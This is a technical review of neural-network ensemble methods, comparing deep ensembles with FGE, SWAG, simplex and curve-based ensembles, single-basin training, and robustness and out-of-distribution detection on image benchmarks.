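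MultiSWAG was a strong baseline. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) had found in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that it clearly beat deep ensembles on highly corrupted images with the same training time. They regard a deep ensemble as a rough form of Bayesian model averaging, with one sample from each of several basins. Most Bayesian methods for neural networks describe a single basin in more detail, while MultiSWAG describes several basins in this detail. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) objects that deep ensembles lack the formal justification of traditional Bayesian methods.

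ESPRO has the same two-level structure as MultiSWAG, with simplexes in place of bell curves. Its best results start from several independently trained networks, so it extends deep ensembles rather than replacing them. The Bayesian interpretation is also loose. Benton and colleagues assume that every network in a simplex is equally probable and that every network outside has probability zero. With 50,000 training images, differences in loss too small to matter for accuracy would make some of these networks vastly more probable than others. Like a temperature of 10,000, the assumption works because it keeps the best-fitting network from dominating the average. The resulting ensemble is good, but that doesn't show that the simplex has the shape of the true posterior.

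### Sampling between networks or around them

A path between models can work well for single networks but poorly for sampling. Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, trained ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 in which every weight has a bell-shaped distribution instead of a single value. Each model has a mean network, which uses the central values, and a Bayesian prediction, which they estimated from 128 random draws. They then followed a straight line from one model to another, changing the centres and spreads of the weights together. As networks became wider, the barrier for the mean network fell, but the barrier for the Bayesian prediction remained large, even at 32 times the standard width.

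The random variation in the weights hardly changed along the line, but the signal it disturbs became weaker. At the midpoint, each layer's weights are the average of two networks' weights, and its input is a mixture of what the two networks would have received. In the ideal case, each network's weights respond only to their own part of the mixture, which halves the squared output relative to the squared input. Averaging the two unrelated outputs halves it again. The variation is then four times as large relative to the signal, and Ryum and Kang measured typical factors of 3.8 to 3.9 for the wider networks. Halving the spreads at the midpoint, with smaller reductions towards the ends, removed most of the barrier. The safe width of a sampling region can therefore change along a path, and a tunnel with the same prior width everywhere doesn't account for this.

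Much of the recent work stays close to trained networks instead of sampling between them. *Compressed Active Subspaces for Scalable Bayesian Inference* (2026) uses gradient-derived directions around one pretrained network. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) applies subspace inference to language models. By contrast, *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) develops a sampler for moving through a connected set of loss minima.

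Sampling around several independently trained networks has produced some of the strongest results. In *Position*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue that such sampling now takes only about as long as the initial training, and they collect evidence that it beats deep ensembles. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 90% to 91% and mean log-likelihood from −0.30 to −0.26. For an image transformer with 22 million weights, accuracy stayed at 77% while the log-likelihood rose from −0.99 to −0.77. But the final model may contain so many samples that running it takes up to 1,000 times as much computation as running a single network, even when ten processors share the work. Sommer and Rügamer consider this the main practical obstacle and want researchers to find ways to compress the samples into a smaller set.

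When the number of runs is limited, training models independently may work better than sampling within each low-loss basin. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) compares the two on models that learn from many datasets how to make predictions for a new table of data. Sampling within each basin removed part of the avoidable error, but a deep ensemble of independently trained models removed more. When both took the same compute to run, the deep ensemble achieved most of the possible gain, and it had no sampler settings or posterior temperature to tune.

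## Why do independently trained ensembles often do better?

An ensemble can correct one member's mistake only if other members get the same example right. Suppose three classifiers each misclassify 20% of images and decide by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, two or more are wrong on only 10.4% of images, but if they always make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong on 20%. Networks from one low-loss region share more mistakes than independently trained networks do, so combining them removes fewer errors.

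In the fast geometric ensembling (FGE) experiments of Garipov and colleagues, two ResNet-164s from one run disagreed on 14.57% of CIFAR-100 test images, compared with 19.97% for two independent ones. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, work out how often two networks would disagree if their mistakes were unrelated. For accuracies a and b and C classes, the share is

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) + (1 − a)(1 − b)(C − 2)/(C − 1).

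The first two terms are the share of images that only one network gets right, and the last is the share that both get wrong with different answers. At the accuracies of these ResNets, about 78%, the formula predicts that two networks disagree on 38 to 39% of images. Even independently trained networks disagree on only about half that share, probably because some images are hard for any network of this kind. For the FGE networks, disagreement is less than 40% of the formula's value.

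For an ensemble to help much, its members' disagreement also has to be large relative to their error rate. *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) proves that an ensemble cannot improve much on its members if they disagree less often than they err. With 100 classes, an improvement is guaranteed only when disagreement is about 1.5 times the average error rate. The ratio of disagreement to error is about 0.66 for the two FGE networks and 0.93 for the independent ones. Neither pair reaches the 1.5 threshold, but the independent pair has more room to improve.

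### Diversity within one mode and across modes

Fort and colleagues measured functional diversity directly by comparing independently trained networks with checkpoints from a single run and with networks sampled around a finished one. To sample these networks, they moved the finished network's weights in random directions, switched off random units (dropout), or drew weights from one of two bell-shaped distributions fitted to the last part of training. They trained three classifiers on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. They reused the most accurate one's design on CIFAR-100 and trained a larger network on ImageNet.

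The sampled networks were often far from their starting point in weight space but made similar predictions. When Fort and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the predictions, the checkpoints and samples from each run clustered together, far from those of other runs.

Counting disagreements alone would make inaccurate networks look diverse. Changing random answers from a 90% accurate ten-class classifier until it is 80% accurate produces a copy that disagrees with the original on about 11% of images. Fort and colleagues therefore divided each network's disagreement with a reference network by its own error rate, and plotted the result against its accuracy. Independently trained networks had a better combination of diversity and accuracy than networks from any of the sampling methods. The gap was larger on harder datasets and with stronger networks, so it may be larger than most of these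 studies found, because they used small classifiers.

Most of the diversity among independently trained networks comes from their random starting weights. Changing only the order of the training data also makes networks differ, but by less. This may be why a sampler that repeatedly raises the learning rate to reach new modes did not match independent training. Fort and colleagues ran this sampler on a ResNet-18 for three cycles of 50 epochs, and its networks were more alike than independently trained ones on both CIFAR datasets.

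A connecting curve is different from the neighbourhood of one mode. Fort and colleagues joined two CIFAR-10 networks by a low-loss path and found that accuracy stayed fairly constant along it, while the predictions came to differ from those of both endpoints. This fits the finding that the network at a curve's midpoint is a useful ensemble member, though in Yun and colleagues' experiments adding it usually helped less than adding another independently trained network.

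Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, found that ResNets from one basin gave the same wrong answer about twice as often as ResNets from different starts. Sharing weights can have a similar effect. BatchEnsemble saves memory by giving all its members the same main weights, with small changes for each. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports that BatchEnsemble's four members hardly ever disagreed in a test on handwritten digits, while the members of a deep ensemble often did.

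Sampling around a mode can still improve a deep ensemble. Fort and colleagues trained several networks independently and drew ten samples around each. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone, though independent training contributed more of the gain.

### How many independent networks is a cheap ensemble worth?

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, put many ensemble methods on one scale. The deep ensemble equivalent of a method with k networks is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that does as well:

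DEE(k) = min { l ≥ 1 : CLL_deep(l) ≥ CLL_method(k) }.

CLL is the mean log-likelihood on test images after temperature scaling. The researchers chose the temperature on half of the test images, measured the likelihood on the other half, and averaged over several random splits. They interpolated linearly between whole ensemble sizes. For example, if two independent networks score −0.80 and three score −0.76, a method that scores −0.78 is equivalent to 2.5 independent networks.

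To get reliable reference values, they trained 1,024 networks on the CIFAR datasets and 50 on ImageNet. For each ensemble method that needs less training compute, the table shows how many independently trained networks match 10 and 100 of its members. SWAG draws its members from a normal distribution centered on one averaged network.

| Network and data | FGE, 10 | FGE, 100 | SWAG, 10 | SWAG, 100 | Snapshots, 10 | Snapshots, 100 |
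|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 33.8 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 17.2 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 100.0 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 26.8 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.4 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 20.0 |

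An ensemble of 100 FGE networks performs as well as an ensemble of 3 to 10 independent ones. Going from 10 to 100 members only about doubles the number of independent networks an FGE ensemble matches, since the new members come from the same region as the old ones. On ImageNet, 50 FGE networks were equivalent to 1.5 independent networks, with an error of 23.28%, compared with 23.86% for a single network and 21.19% for five independent ones.

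Snapshot ensembles keep improving for longer because their long cycles take them into different modes. But training a hundred snapshots takes 4,000 epochs, as many as training 13 independent ResNet-164s, and on CIFAR-100 the snapshots performed only as well as 6.3 independent networks. The Wide ResNet's score of 100 on CIFAR-10 is also suspicious. Ashukha and colleagues think the independent networks in that comparison may not have trained for long enough.

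High scores can exaggerate differences because deep ensembles improve little once they are large. With ResNet-164 on CIFAR-10, ten independent networks had an error of 3.50% and a hundred had 3.34%, so matching 50 networks rather than 10 makes little practical difference. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* gives five networks as a common size for a deep ensemble and reports that adding more brings smaller gains.

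### Five networks held to one basin

FGE and SWAG start from a network that has finished most or all of its training, so their weakness doesn't show that one basin lacks good ensembles. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, tested this with five-member ensembles of ResNet20s, a small classifier. They used two ways of keeping all five networks in one basin:

- A constrained ensemble trains one network for the first part of the run and then makes five copies, which finish training separately with the data in different orders. On CIFAR-100 the split comes after 40 of 190 epochs.
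- A constant-rate ensemble trains one network for 190 epochs, then continues at a fixed learning rate of 0.01 and saves another network every 190 epochs.

Lion and colleagues matched the training budgets by training each member of the constrained ensemble for as many epochs as a member of the deep ensemble. The constrained networks share their first 40 epochs, so training their ensemble could take about a sixth less computation in practice.

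To check that the networks were in one basin, the researchers averaged the weights of all five in random proportions:

q = Acc(Σ λᵢθᵢ) − Σ λᵢ Acc(θᵢ).

Here θᵢ are the weights of network i, Acc is test accuracy, and the shares λᵢ add up to 1. If the mixtures are as accurate as the members, q is near zero or positive. Over 50 random mixtures on CIFAR-100, q averaged −68 percentage points for the deep ensemble, +0.9 for the constrained one, and +3.3 for the constant-rate one.

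The table gives ensemble accuracy (%), averaged over three repetitions. The last column is for a further method, distillation.

| Network and data | Deep | Constrained | Constant rate | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 94.43 | 94.17 | 94.00 | 94.46 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 78.15 | 75.92 | 74.95 | 77.56 |
| ResNet20, Tiny ImageNet | 62.85 | 59.83 | 58.36 | 62.61 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 85.10 | 84.28 | – | 84.55 |
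| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 59.88 | 57.81 | – | 58.70 |
| Transformer, Tiny ImageNet | 44.05 | 39.50 | – | 42.31 |

With ResNet20s on CIFAR-10, staying in one basin hardly matters. On CIFAR-100 it costs the constrained ensemble 2.2 points and the constant-rate ensemble 3.2.

Individually, the constrained networks average 73.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, almost the same as the members of the deep ensemble. Combining them adds only 2.4 points, whereas combining the independent networks adds 4.7. The difference must therefore come from how much the networks' mistakes overlap within each ensemble. When Lion and colleagues varied the time of the split, later splits made the networks better connected and less diverse.

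### Bringing other basins' knowledge into one

Lion and colleagues then asked whether a basin contains better ensembles that ordinary training doesn't find. They used distillation, which trains one network to imitate another's predictions. The teachers were independently trained networks from other basins. Each student started from the same partly trained network as in the constrained ensemble, which kept all the students in one basin. For an image whose true class is y, the loss is

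(1 − β) τ² KL(p_teacher, p_student) − β ln p_student(y).

KL measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities. The temperature τ, set to 3, softens both sets in the KL term so that the student also learns from the teacher's less likely answers. Setting β = 1 gives ordinary training, while the table uses β = 0.2, which mainly trains the student to imitate the teacher.

Distillation raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.92% to 77.56% and closed almost the whole gap on Tiny ImageNet. The networks remained jointly connected, with q between −1.4 and +0.4 for the ResNets. Lion and colleagues conclude that a single basin contains networks diverse enough for a strong ensemble, but that they are hard to find through training without information from other basins. They don't propose this as a practical method, because it requires training the deep ensemble first.

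The distilled networks are also better individually, with a mean accuracy of 75.3% on CIFAR-100. To test whether this explains the gain, the researchers applied the same distillation to the members of a deep ensemble. The members improved by about as much, to 75.2%, but the ensemble's accuracy rose only from 78.15% to 78.42%. The researchers infer that better members alone would not have helped the single-basin ensemble.

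By the same figures, the ensembles still differ in diversity. When the individual networks are nearly equally accurate, combining them adds 3.2 points if they come from different basins and 2.2 if they come from the same one. Combining the networks of the constrained ensemble, which did not use distillation, added 2.4 points, so distillation seems to have improved the individual networks more than it increased their diversity. The experiment shows that one basin can contain an ensemble almost as accurate as a deep ensemble, but it gives weaker evidence that the networks in that basin are equally diverse.

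The gap that remained after distillation was larger for the transformers, at 1.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on Tiny ImageNet. These transformers were small and trained from scratch, so the results provide little evidence about large pretrained models.

Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its predictions, so if reordering brought all five independent networks into one basin, that basin would contain an exact equivalent of the deep ensemble. But after Lion and colleagues matched every network to the first one, mixtures on CIFAR-100 were still 45 points less accurate than the members. Matching all five to each other only reduced the gap to 41 points.

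Other results support the view that networks in the same basin can behave differently. Wortsman and colleagues trained a line of networks whose two ends made a good ensemble. *Flat oceans* (2026) finds that loss and error can stay stable along straight lines between closely related networks while the outputs change appreciably. Fort and colleagues' results do not contradict this, because they sampled around a finished network, while Lion and colleagues split the runs early.

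Networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model usually share a basin too. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev et al., 2023) compared an ensemble of five ResNet-50s fine-tuned from the same pretrained model with an ensemble of five fine-tuned from separately pretrained models. On SUN-397, a dataset of scene photographs, accuracy was 62.2% with the shared pretrained model and 64.7% with separate ones. On CIFAR-10 the difference was only 0.2 points.

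Sadrtdinov and colleagues narrowed the gap by exploring the basin better. They fine-tuned one network normally and then started each of the others from it with a higher learning rate, which raised accuracy on SUN-397 to 64.2%. When they pushed the networks out of the basin, the networks lost the benefits of pretraining and the ensemble got worse.

### What should a comparison hold equal?

A fair comparison can give each method the same number of networks, the same amount of training, or the same amount of computation per prediction. The best method depends on which of these is fixed.

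Independently trained ensembles usually do better when every ensemble has the same number of full networks. In Ashukha and colleagues' CIFAR experiments, five FGE networks performed as well as 1.2 to 3.2 independent ones. Lion and colleagues' deep ensembles also beat both kinds of ordinary single-basin training on every dataset, though only slightly with ResNets on CIFAR-10. A connecting curve can do better than these methods, as Garipov and colleagues' two-network ensembles showed, but both endpoints must be trained first. Ashukha and colleagues did not include curve ensembles, so their results don't show how many independent networks would match several points from one curve.

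Methods such as FGE, which save networks during training, compare best with independent training when both use the same amount of compute, because they can collect many members in the time it takes to train one or two networks. FGE beat independent training in all of Garipov and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, but the CIFAR-10 results were mixed. Ashukha and colleagues found that FGE and similar methods matched deep ensembles with two to five times fewer epochs on the CIFAR datasets, but they warn that a poor choice of learning rate or cycle length can remove the saving.

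FGE's advantage comes from having more members. When Lion and colleagues matched both training and ensemble size, the deep ensemble did better. Stern and colleagues' retest also found almost no gain from FGE on a ResNet-18, and FGE's results on ImageNet are weak. Few runs have been repeated at larger budgets, and there are no comparable tests on large pretrained models. Comparing methods by total compute also leaves out waiting time. Independent networks can train in parallel, while FGE has to collect the networks in each run one after another.

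Deep ensembles generally perform better when the number of forward passes per image is fixed. In Ashukha and colleagues' experiments, methods that need less training took up to 25 times as much computation per image to match deep ensembles.

The choice between FGE and a deep ensemble depends on how often people will use the model. With ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, ten FGE networks perform as well as three independently trained networks and take 200 epochs to train instead of 900. FGE saves 700 passes through 50,000 training images. If training on an image takes about as much compute as running the network on it three times, the saving equals 105 million runs. But FGE needs ten runs for every new image instead of three, so the extra runs use up the saving after about 15 million images.

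Exceptions occur when the inference budget is small. If only one network can be run per image, an ensemble is not an option, but stochastic weight averaging improves on an ordinary network. Yun and colleagues' bridge networks can also beat two independent networks with less computation per image, but they require much more training. None of these studies compared bridge networks with a deep ensemble distilled into a single network, which would be a natural competitor.

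Test-time augmentation is another alternative, and it needs no extra training. It runs a network on randomly cropped and flipped copies of an image and averages the predictions. On ImageNet, fifty such runs of one ResNet-50 lowered its error from 23.86% to 21.06%, better than fifty FGE networks without augmentation and about as good as five independent networks. A deep ensemble can use the same method without extra computation by giving each member a different copy, which lowered the error of a fifty-member ensemble from 20.63% to 19.39%. Most comparisons of curve ensembles and FGE leave out both this baseline and a single larger network that takes as much computation to run as the ensemble.

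## Do the gains hold on corrupted or unfamiliar images?

The usual test of robustness to corrupted images is CIFAR-10-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released in 2019. It contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, each at five levels of severity. Researchers train a classifier on clean images and measure its accuracy, likelihood and calibration at each level. The benchmark does not cover changes in spurious features, such as a background that usually appears with one class in training but not at test time.

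Ovadia and colleagues compared many ways of estimating uncertainty on a range of classification tasks. They found that deep ensembles handled shifted data best on most measures, and that about five members were enough. The methods ranked similarly across tasks, except on MNIST. Recalibrating a trained network, as temperature scaling does, was inadequate once the data had shifted.

### Better overall, or more robust?

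An ensemble that does well on corrupted images may simply be a better classifier. Suppose single networks with 94% accuracy on clean images get 76% on corrupted ones, and single networks with 96% get 79%. An ensemble of several 94% networks then scores 96% on clean images and 79% on corrupted ones. It gains 3 points on corrupted images, and its drop from clean to corrupted is 17 points instead of 18, but a single network with 96% clean accuracy would have done the same. Effective robustness is the accuracy on shifted data beyond what accuracy on ordinary data predicts, so this ensemble has none. If it had scored 82% on the corrupted images, its effective robustness would have been 3 points.

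Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, looked for effective robustness in deep ensembles. They established the trend for single networks with 137 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 78 ImageNet classifiers of many designs. To build the ensembles, they trained ten designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, five times each, and combined four copies at a time. They tested on corrupted images, on new photographs that other researchers had collected in the same way as the original test sets, and on CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but takes images from ImageNet.

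The ensembles followed the same trend as the single networks. When Abe and colleagues fitted a separate line to each group, the coefficients differed by at most 1%. They also found no clear difference in negative log-likelihood. On shifted data, the ensembles were no better calibrated than single networks that were equally well calibrated on ordinary data. Combining networks of different designs did not help either.

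A larger network could match an ensemble's gains, largely on the same images. An ensemble of four ResNet-18s and a single Wide ResNet had nearly the same Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities), about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on the newly collected images. Both improved on a single ResNet-18, and their improvements on individual images had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

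These results also challenge a common explanation of why ensembles recognise unfamiliar data, which is that their members disagree more there. Abe and colleagues measure the uncertainty of a prediction as

U = 1 − Σ p_c²,

where p_c is the probability of class c. U is 0 when one class gets all the probability, and it grows as the probabilities even out. An ensemble's uncertainty is then exactly the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance of their predictions. For example, if two networks give two classes probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.34. The ensemble predicts (0.7, 0.3), which has an uncertainty of 0.42. The remaining 0.08 is the variance.

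This variance rose on shifted data, but so did the uncertainty of the individual members. When Abe and colleagues compared images on which the members were equally uncertain, the variance was nearly the same for ordinary and shifted data. They calculated that exact Bayesian inference would still show more variance on unfamiliar data in such a comparison. Disagreement in a deep ensemble is therefore an imperfect substitute for disagreement among networks drawn from the true posterior.

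Abe and colleagues accept that ensembles are more accurate than their members on shifted data. They recommend ensembles as a dependable way to improve a network, partly because training a single network that does equally well is not always easy. But their results imply that higher accuracy on shifted data is not enough to show effective robustness. ESPRO, the simplex method of Benton and colleagues, was more accurate than deep ensembles on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but it was also more accurate on clean ones, so its advantage may involve no effective robustness. Abe and colleagues did not test ensembles built from curves or simplexes.

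### Flattening the ground around a curve

Training an ordinary connecting curve keeps the loss low along the curve but does not control the loss a short distance to either side. Calatrava, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *SAM-on-the-Curve*, suspect that such a curve can run along a narrow strip of low loss and that the networks on it are fragile when the data shift. They therefore train the curve to stay in wide low-loss regions.

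Their method builds on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an existing way to train a single network. Ordinary training lowers the loss L(w) at the current weights w. SAM lowers the highest loss within a small distance ρ of them:

max L(w + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Suppose two valleys both have a loss of 0.10 at the bottom, and moving a distance d to the side adds 100d² in the narrow one and d² in the wide one. Ordinary training favors neither, because the loss at the bottom is the same. SAM minimizes the highest loss within a distance ρ. With ρ = 0.05, that loss is 0.35 in the narrow valley and 0.1025 in the wide one, so SAM favors the wide one.

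Calatrava and colleagues apply this to every point on a cubic Bezier curve, which has two control points:

φ(t) = (1 − t)³w₁ + 3t(1 − t)²θ₁ + 3t²(1 − t)θ₂ + t³w₂.

With two control points, training can shape the curve near each endpoint separately. The quantity to minimise is the highest nearby loss, averaged over the curve:

J(θ) = E[max L(φ(t) + ε) over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ], t ~ U(0, 1).

Finding the true maximum at every step would take far too long, so the method assumes that it lies in the steepest uphill direction. Each training step works as follows:

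1. Draw four values of t and compute the weights φ(t) for each.
2. Find the gradient g of the loss at φ(t) on a batch of images.
3. Move uphill by ε̂ = ρg/‖g‖, a step of length ρ.
4. Find the gradient again at φ(t) + ε̂, using the same batch.
5. Multiply this second gradient by each control point's share in φ(t), average over the four values of t, and move the control points in the opposite direction.

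The uphill move is temporary. It only determines where to measure the second gradient, and the endpoints stay fixed throughout.

Calatrava and colleagues used a ρ of 0.05 for their main experiments. On a ResNet-18 curve for CIFAR-10, the loss at the midpoint could rise by 0.69 within that distance after ordinary curve training. Sharpness-aware training reduced this to 0.36, as it is designed to do. The midpoint's accuracy on clean images changed little, from 92.07% to 92.33%.

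They also report that the variance of the loss was 26.7 times lower along the new curve, at 0.0021 instead of 0.056. The 0.056 figure doesn't fit their other results. The loss along the ordinary curve averaged 0.244 and peaked at 0.285, which limits its variance to about 0.01.

The differences were larger on blurred images. The table shows the midpoint's accuracy (%) at the highest severity for four kinds of blur.

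| Blur | ResNet-18, ordinary curve | ResNet-18, sharpness-aware | VGG-16, ordinary curve | VGG-16, sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 30.27 | 35.98 | 36.09 | 39.88 |
| Defocus | 46.35 | 52.44 | 45.80 | 49.88 |
| Glass | 40.28 | 41.00 | 44.86 | 46.01 |
| Motion | 55.38 | 58.79 | 54.33 | 57.82 |

The gain for ResNet-18 ranges from 6.09 points on defocus blur to 0.72 on glass blur, but it mostly disappears when the blur is mild. At the lowest severity, the sharpness-aware midpoint was about 0.1 points worse on three of the four blurs. On glass blur, it was also worse at the second and fourth severity levels. VGG-16 improved at every level.

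It is not obvious that flatness in weight space should help with blur, which changes the image rather than the weights. In a single layer, changing the input x by δ has the same effect on the output as adding Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² to the weight matrix W. But this equivalent weight change is different for every image and may be much larger than ρ. Calatrava and colleagues themselves warn that flatness in weight space need not make a network robust to changed inputs.

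The experiments don't show what causes the gain or how widely it holds. They used only one pair of endpoints per architecture, so the result may partly depend on that pair. They tested blur but not noise, weather or the other corruptions in the benchmark. They lack two natural controls, an ordinary curve between endpoints trained with SAM and a single network trained with SAM. Without the single-network control, we can't tell whether the curve makes a network more robust to blur than SAM alone does. The experiments also have no ensemble baseline, so they don't show whether averaging the two endpoints' predictions would work better than the midpoint.

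The midpoint is also an unusual choice for getting one good network. On clean images, it was the weakest part of the ordinary ResNet-18 curve, while both curves did especially well at t = 0.9, where the sharpness-aware one reached 94.00% accuracy. Calatrava and colleagues chose the midpoint because it is farthest from the endpoints, which makes it the hardest test of the connection. The advantage on blurred images varied along the curve, with spikes at the midpoint and the quarter points.

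Calatrava and colleagues put more emphasis on loss barriers. Under severe Gaussian blur, the ResNet-18 midpoint had a barrier of −1.36 on the sharpness-aware curve and +0.38 on the ordinary one. A negative barrier means that the midpoint has a lower loss than the average of the two endpoints, but it may still have a higher loss than the better endpoint. If the endpoints have losses of 2 and 4 and the midpoint has 2.5, the barrier is −0.5, even though the first endpoint has the lowest loss. The researchers attribute the negative values to the endpoints having been trained without any pressure towards flatness.

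The barriers also suggest that much of the improvement comes from lower confidence in wrong predictions. Both curves have the same endpoints, so the difference between their barriers is the difference between their midpoint losses. Under glass blur, the sharpness-aware midpoint's loss was 0.85 lower, but its accuracy was only 0.72 points higher. It probably made nearly as many mistakes, but with less confidence. Temperature scaling might have produced some of this improvement without a new curve, but the paper does not report results with it.

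Training with the new method is also much slower. On a small image transformer, an epoch took 39.4 seconds, 5.6 times as long as the 7.0 seconds with the ordinary method. Computing two gradients instead of one explains only a factor of about two. The ordinary method may also have sampled fewer points on the curve per step, and if it did so in the blur experiments, the comparison there was uneven. Accuracy still dipped in the middle of the transformer's curves, to about 77% on CIFAR-10 compared with about 87% at the endpoints. Calatrava and colleagues did not test these curves on blurred images.

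### When the training data differ

A shift can also occur between training sets, for example when two hospitals each train a copy of a model on their own patients' data. Hepburn and colleagues tested whether two copies trained on different data still end up in the same basin, as weight averaging requires. They gave both networks the same starting weights and, where possible, the same random choices during training, so that only the data could make them diverge.

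They split the data in three ways. The mildest split divided CIFAR-10 or MNIST at random into halves with equal class proportions. They call this a covariate shift, although two random halves differ only by chance. In a stronger split, one half contained 20% of the images from the first five classes and 80% of those from the other five, and the other half contained the rest. In the third, they trained networks on satellite images of the same places recorded at different wavelengths of light.

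The table shows results for CIFAR-10. The last column compares the interpolated network's accuracy at the barrier with the average accuracy of the two endpoints.

| Network | Class split | Batch size | Learning rate | Barrier | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 50/50 | 32 | 0.0001 | 1.05 | −43.3 |
| VGG-11 | 50/50 | 1,024 | 0.0001 | 0.00 | −1.2 |
| ResNet-22 | 50/50 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 1.71 | −28.3 |
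| ResNet-22 | 50/50 | 1,024 | 0.0001 | 0.14 | −1.1 |
| ResNet-22 | 20/80 | 1,024 | 0.0001 | 1.95 | −29.0 |

Even random halves could separate the networks, and larger batches or a lower learning rate brought them back together. Hepburn and colleagues explain this with a formula for the amount of random noise in training:

g = ε(N/B − 1),

where ε is the learning rate, N the number of training images and B the batch size. For VGG-11, with 25,000 images, raising the batch size from 32 to 1,024 lowers g from 0.078 to 0.0023. Different data push the networks in different directions in much the same way as random noise does. Averaging over more images per step, or taking smaller steps, keeps the two networks closer together.

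This remedy didn't keep the ResNets connected when the classes were unbalanced, although VGG-11 still had no barrier under the same imbalance. Large batches may also lead to sharper minima, which some researchers associate with worse results on new data.

Averaging two networks can produce an inaccurate one even when the loss barrier between them is small. Two VGG-19s trained on random halves of the data had a barrier of only 0.27, but accuracy between them fell by 24.6 points. On the satellite images, the barriers were close to zero, yet average precision fell by up to 15 points, with the largest drops when the wavelengths were far apart. Overfitting can also hide a barrier. In one test with simple networks trained from different starting weights, the straight line between them had a clear barrier on the training images. On the test images, the endpoints' loss was already so high that the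 barrier showed up only as a flat stretch. Anyone averaging two networks should therefore check the averaged network's accuracy on new data as well as its loss.

Connected networks also made weaker ensembles than networks trained from different starting weights. Two ResNet-22s from one basin gave the same wrong answer on 19.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10.5% for two from different starting weights. Ensemble accuracy was 72.2% for the connected networks and 78.2% for the others. VGG-11 showed nearly the same gap, at 72.9% and 78.0%. The connected networks lay on the line between two networks trained on different halves of the data. The others all trained on the same half, so their higher accuracy did not come from more training data. They did require more training runs, since the connected networks all came from just two trained networks. Lion and colleagues used distillation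 to show that a single basin can contain better ensembles than these connected ones.

### Equally good networks, different blind spots

To test out-of-distribution detection, researchers usually give each image a score, set a threshold that 95% of the familiar images pass, and measure the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. This is the false positive rate, and lower is better.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that networks with almost equal accuracy on familiar images can differ greatly on this test. They trained five DenseNet-121s on ImageNet from different random seeds, with accuracies between 74.25% and 74.46%. They then showed the networks iNaturalist pictures of plants that belonged to none of the training classes. The table gives false positive rates (%) for three detectors. The first uses the highest class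 probability, Energy combines the raw scores of all classes, and RankFeat removes the strongest component of the network's internal features before computing a score.

| Detector | Best of five networks | Worst of five | Mean | Ensemble of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 55.7 | 61.0 | 58.4 | 53.4 |
| Energy | 52.9 | 60.9 | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| RankFeat | 46.6 | 84.7 | 63.1 | 40.9 |

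Changing the random seed nearly doubled RankFeat's false positive rate and could change which detector looked better. On one network, Energy mistook 53.3% of the unfamiliar images for familiar ones and RankFeat mistook 84.7%, while on another the rates were 60.9% and 46.6%. The results of testing a new detector on a single network may therefore be mostly due to chance.

Fang and colleagues build their ensembles by averaging the networks' raw scores or internal features before applying the detector. With all three detectors, ensembles of four had a lower average false positive rate than the best single network. The results also varied less, and RankFeat's standard deviation fell from 14.0 points to 5.4. Some of that fall comes from the experiment's design, because any two ensembles of four chosen from the same five networks share at least three members and could hardly differ as much as single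 networks do.

Fang and colleagues tested networks from one basin, which they made by moving a trained network's weights short distances in random directions. Combining these networks slightly improved both accuracy and detection with the Energy detector, but combining independently trained networks improved both more. Fang and colleagues did not test networks from a connecting curve. The work on functional diversity suggests that such networks may differ more from one another than random neighbours of a single network do, but that work used familiar images.

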